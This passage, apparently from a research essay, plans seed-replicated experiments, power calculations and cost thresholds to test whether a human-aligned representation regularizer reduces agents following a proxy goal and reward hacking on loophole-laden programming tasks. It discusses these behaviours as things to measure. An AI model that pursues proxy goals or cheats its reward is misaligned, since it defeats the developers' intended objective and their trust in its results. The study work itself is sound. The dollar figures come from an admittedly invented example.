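Each arm needs more than one trained model. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and another run with the same settings could produce a model with a different goal. Testing one model per arm on thousands of levels would show precisely how those four models behave, but not whether the regularizer caused the differences between them.

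Ordinary test scores can hide this variation. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same language model 100 times and changed only the random seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar kinds of examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on unfamiliar sentences that swapped subject and object. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a similar pattern in speech recognition. Across six seeds, error rates differed by 0.04 points on familiar recordings and 8.57 points on a different collection.

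Adding test levels can't remove this variation between runs. Suppose agents follow the proxy in half of the test levels on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. With eight runs tested on 256 levels each, the average would have a standard error of 7.2 points. Testing each agent on 10,000 levels would reduce the standard error only to 7.1 points, but using 32 runs with 256 levels each would reduce it to 3.6.

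Each run should also repeat the regularizer's fine-tuning. If all the agents in an arm started from one fine-tuned model, the experiment would test that model rather than the method. Ideally, researchers would repeat pretraining too, but few can afford to. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, the largest with only 410 million parameters.

### How many runs

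Suppose 20% of ordinary runs produce an agent that usually follows the proxy, and the regularizer lowers this to 15%. The standard approximation for the number of runs per arm is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.20 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.15. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size (80% power). The formula gives about 900 runs per arm, or 3,600 for all four arms.

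| Share of runs that follow the proxy | Relative reduction | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 4% | 80% | 60 |
| 20% to 10% | 50% | 200 |
| 20% to 15% | 25% | 900 |
| 20% to 18.4% | 8% | 9,500 |

The top row is close to the company's break-even point in the example, and the bottom row is close to society's. The company could therefore learn what it needs from a fairly small experiment, but such an experiment could easily fail to detect an effect that would be worthwhile for society.

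Small models make 3,600 runs affordable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with loopholes. A run took about 13 GPU-hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 49 for one with 4 billion. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 3,600 such runs would cost about $120,000 for the smaller model and $440,000 for the larger one, plus the cost of fine-tuning with the regularizer.

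The same design is too expensive at frontier scale. Even at only $10 million per run, the total would be $36 billion. Running enough repeats is difficult even with moderately large models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion parameters and found that changing only the seed moved one model's score by 7.7 points. They calculated that confirming their largest effect would take about 11 runs per recipe, which was more than their budget allowed.

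Larger models may vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. But the researchers compared next-word predictions, and models that predict the same words may still pursue different goals.

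An experiment on small models could be worth its price even to a company. Suppose the regularizer has a 10% chance of preventing 90% of the harm and otherwise does nothing. Adopting it untested would cost the company $79 million for an expected benefit of $9 million. If the company could first learn whether the regularizer works, it would adopt it only if it does, for a net gain of $11 million. Since the chance of that is 10%, perfect information would be worth $1.1 million to the company. It would be worth about $71 million to society. Small models can't provide perfect information about large ones, so the real values are lower.

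### Cheaper measures

Classifying each run as either following the proxy or not discards information. Researchers could instead record the share of test levels in which each agent follows the proxy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the formula for such a graded measure, which at 80% power becomes:

*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

Here Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs. For a 5-point difference and a σ of 20 points, the experiment needs about 250 runs per arm instead of 900. But if each agent either always or never follows the proxy, σ is about 40 points and the graded measure doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. A small pilot would show which case applies.

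In reward-hacking tests, researchers can also record when cheating takes over. Deng and colleagues define this onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. The onset also varies a lot between runs. When they used five runs to predict the typical onset in five others with the same settings, the prediction was off by 24% on average. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, was off by 11%. The simulator might help researchers choose settings for the experiment, but it would need new reference runs for each arm because the regularizer could change how cheating spreads.

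A later onset would have some value, since a developer could stop training before cheating took over. But the regularizer would have to compete with simply reordering the training problems. Four orderings that Deng and colleagues chose with their simulator delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments suggest another measure, the share of training levels that must be distinguishing before an agent learns the intended goal. In one of their mazes, ordinary training needed about 10%. Methods that seek out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score needed 1% or less. If human-like representations lowered the share that ordinary training needs, a developer could value the improvement by what it would otherwise cost to find and label the extra examples.

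### Results that would change the decision

The following thresholds are proposals based on the invented example, and a developer should recalculate them with its own numbers. They also assume that a third of any reduction seen in small models carries over to a frontier model, though nobody knows the true fraction.

Society's break-even point is a 7.9% reduction at frontier scale, which would require a reduction of about 24% in small models. A frontier trial would therefore be justified if, in the small-model tests, the human-aligned arm had at least 25% fewer proxy-following runs than both the unaligned and shuffled arms, and chance were an unlikely explanation. The reduction should also persist in the largest models tested and after further reinforcement learning. If a third of a 25% reduction carried over to frontier scale, it would prevent about $83 million of expected harm. Costs other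 than lost performance are $54 million, which leaves $29 million to cover lost performance, so that loss should be no more than about 0.6%.

A company would still have little reason to adopt the method alone, because its share of that benefit is only $8 million. Even if the regularizer eliminated proxy-following in small models, the company's benefit would be only $33 million. After paying for data, compute and engineering, it would break even only if delay and lost performance cost no more than $14 million. A trial on a copy of a finished model would be cheaper than adoption. It would cost about $19 million, which several companies or a government could share, and it wouldn't delay a release.

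If the human-aligned and unaligned arms follow the proxy equally often, *r* is zero and robustness is the only remaining reason to use the method. The product gains then have to cover the whole cost, which in the example means saving at least 1.1% of the computing bill. An image company could set a much lower threshold, because it would need only judgments about photographs and could fine-tune a small model in hours. If the unaligned teacher produces the same gains, the company should use that teacher and skip the human data.

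A developer should stop if the regularizer clearly made the representations more human-like, the experiment ruled out a 25% reduction in proxy-following, and the product did not improve enough to cover the cost. With 900 runs per arm and no observed difference, the margin of error would be about 3.7 points, small enough to rule out a fall from 20% to 15%. If the margin of error still includes both zero and a 5-point fall, the developer needs more runs before deciding. A company acting alone should also stop if the performance loss exceeds 0.9%, because even preventing all of the harm would then not cover its costs.
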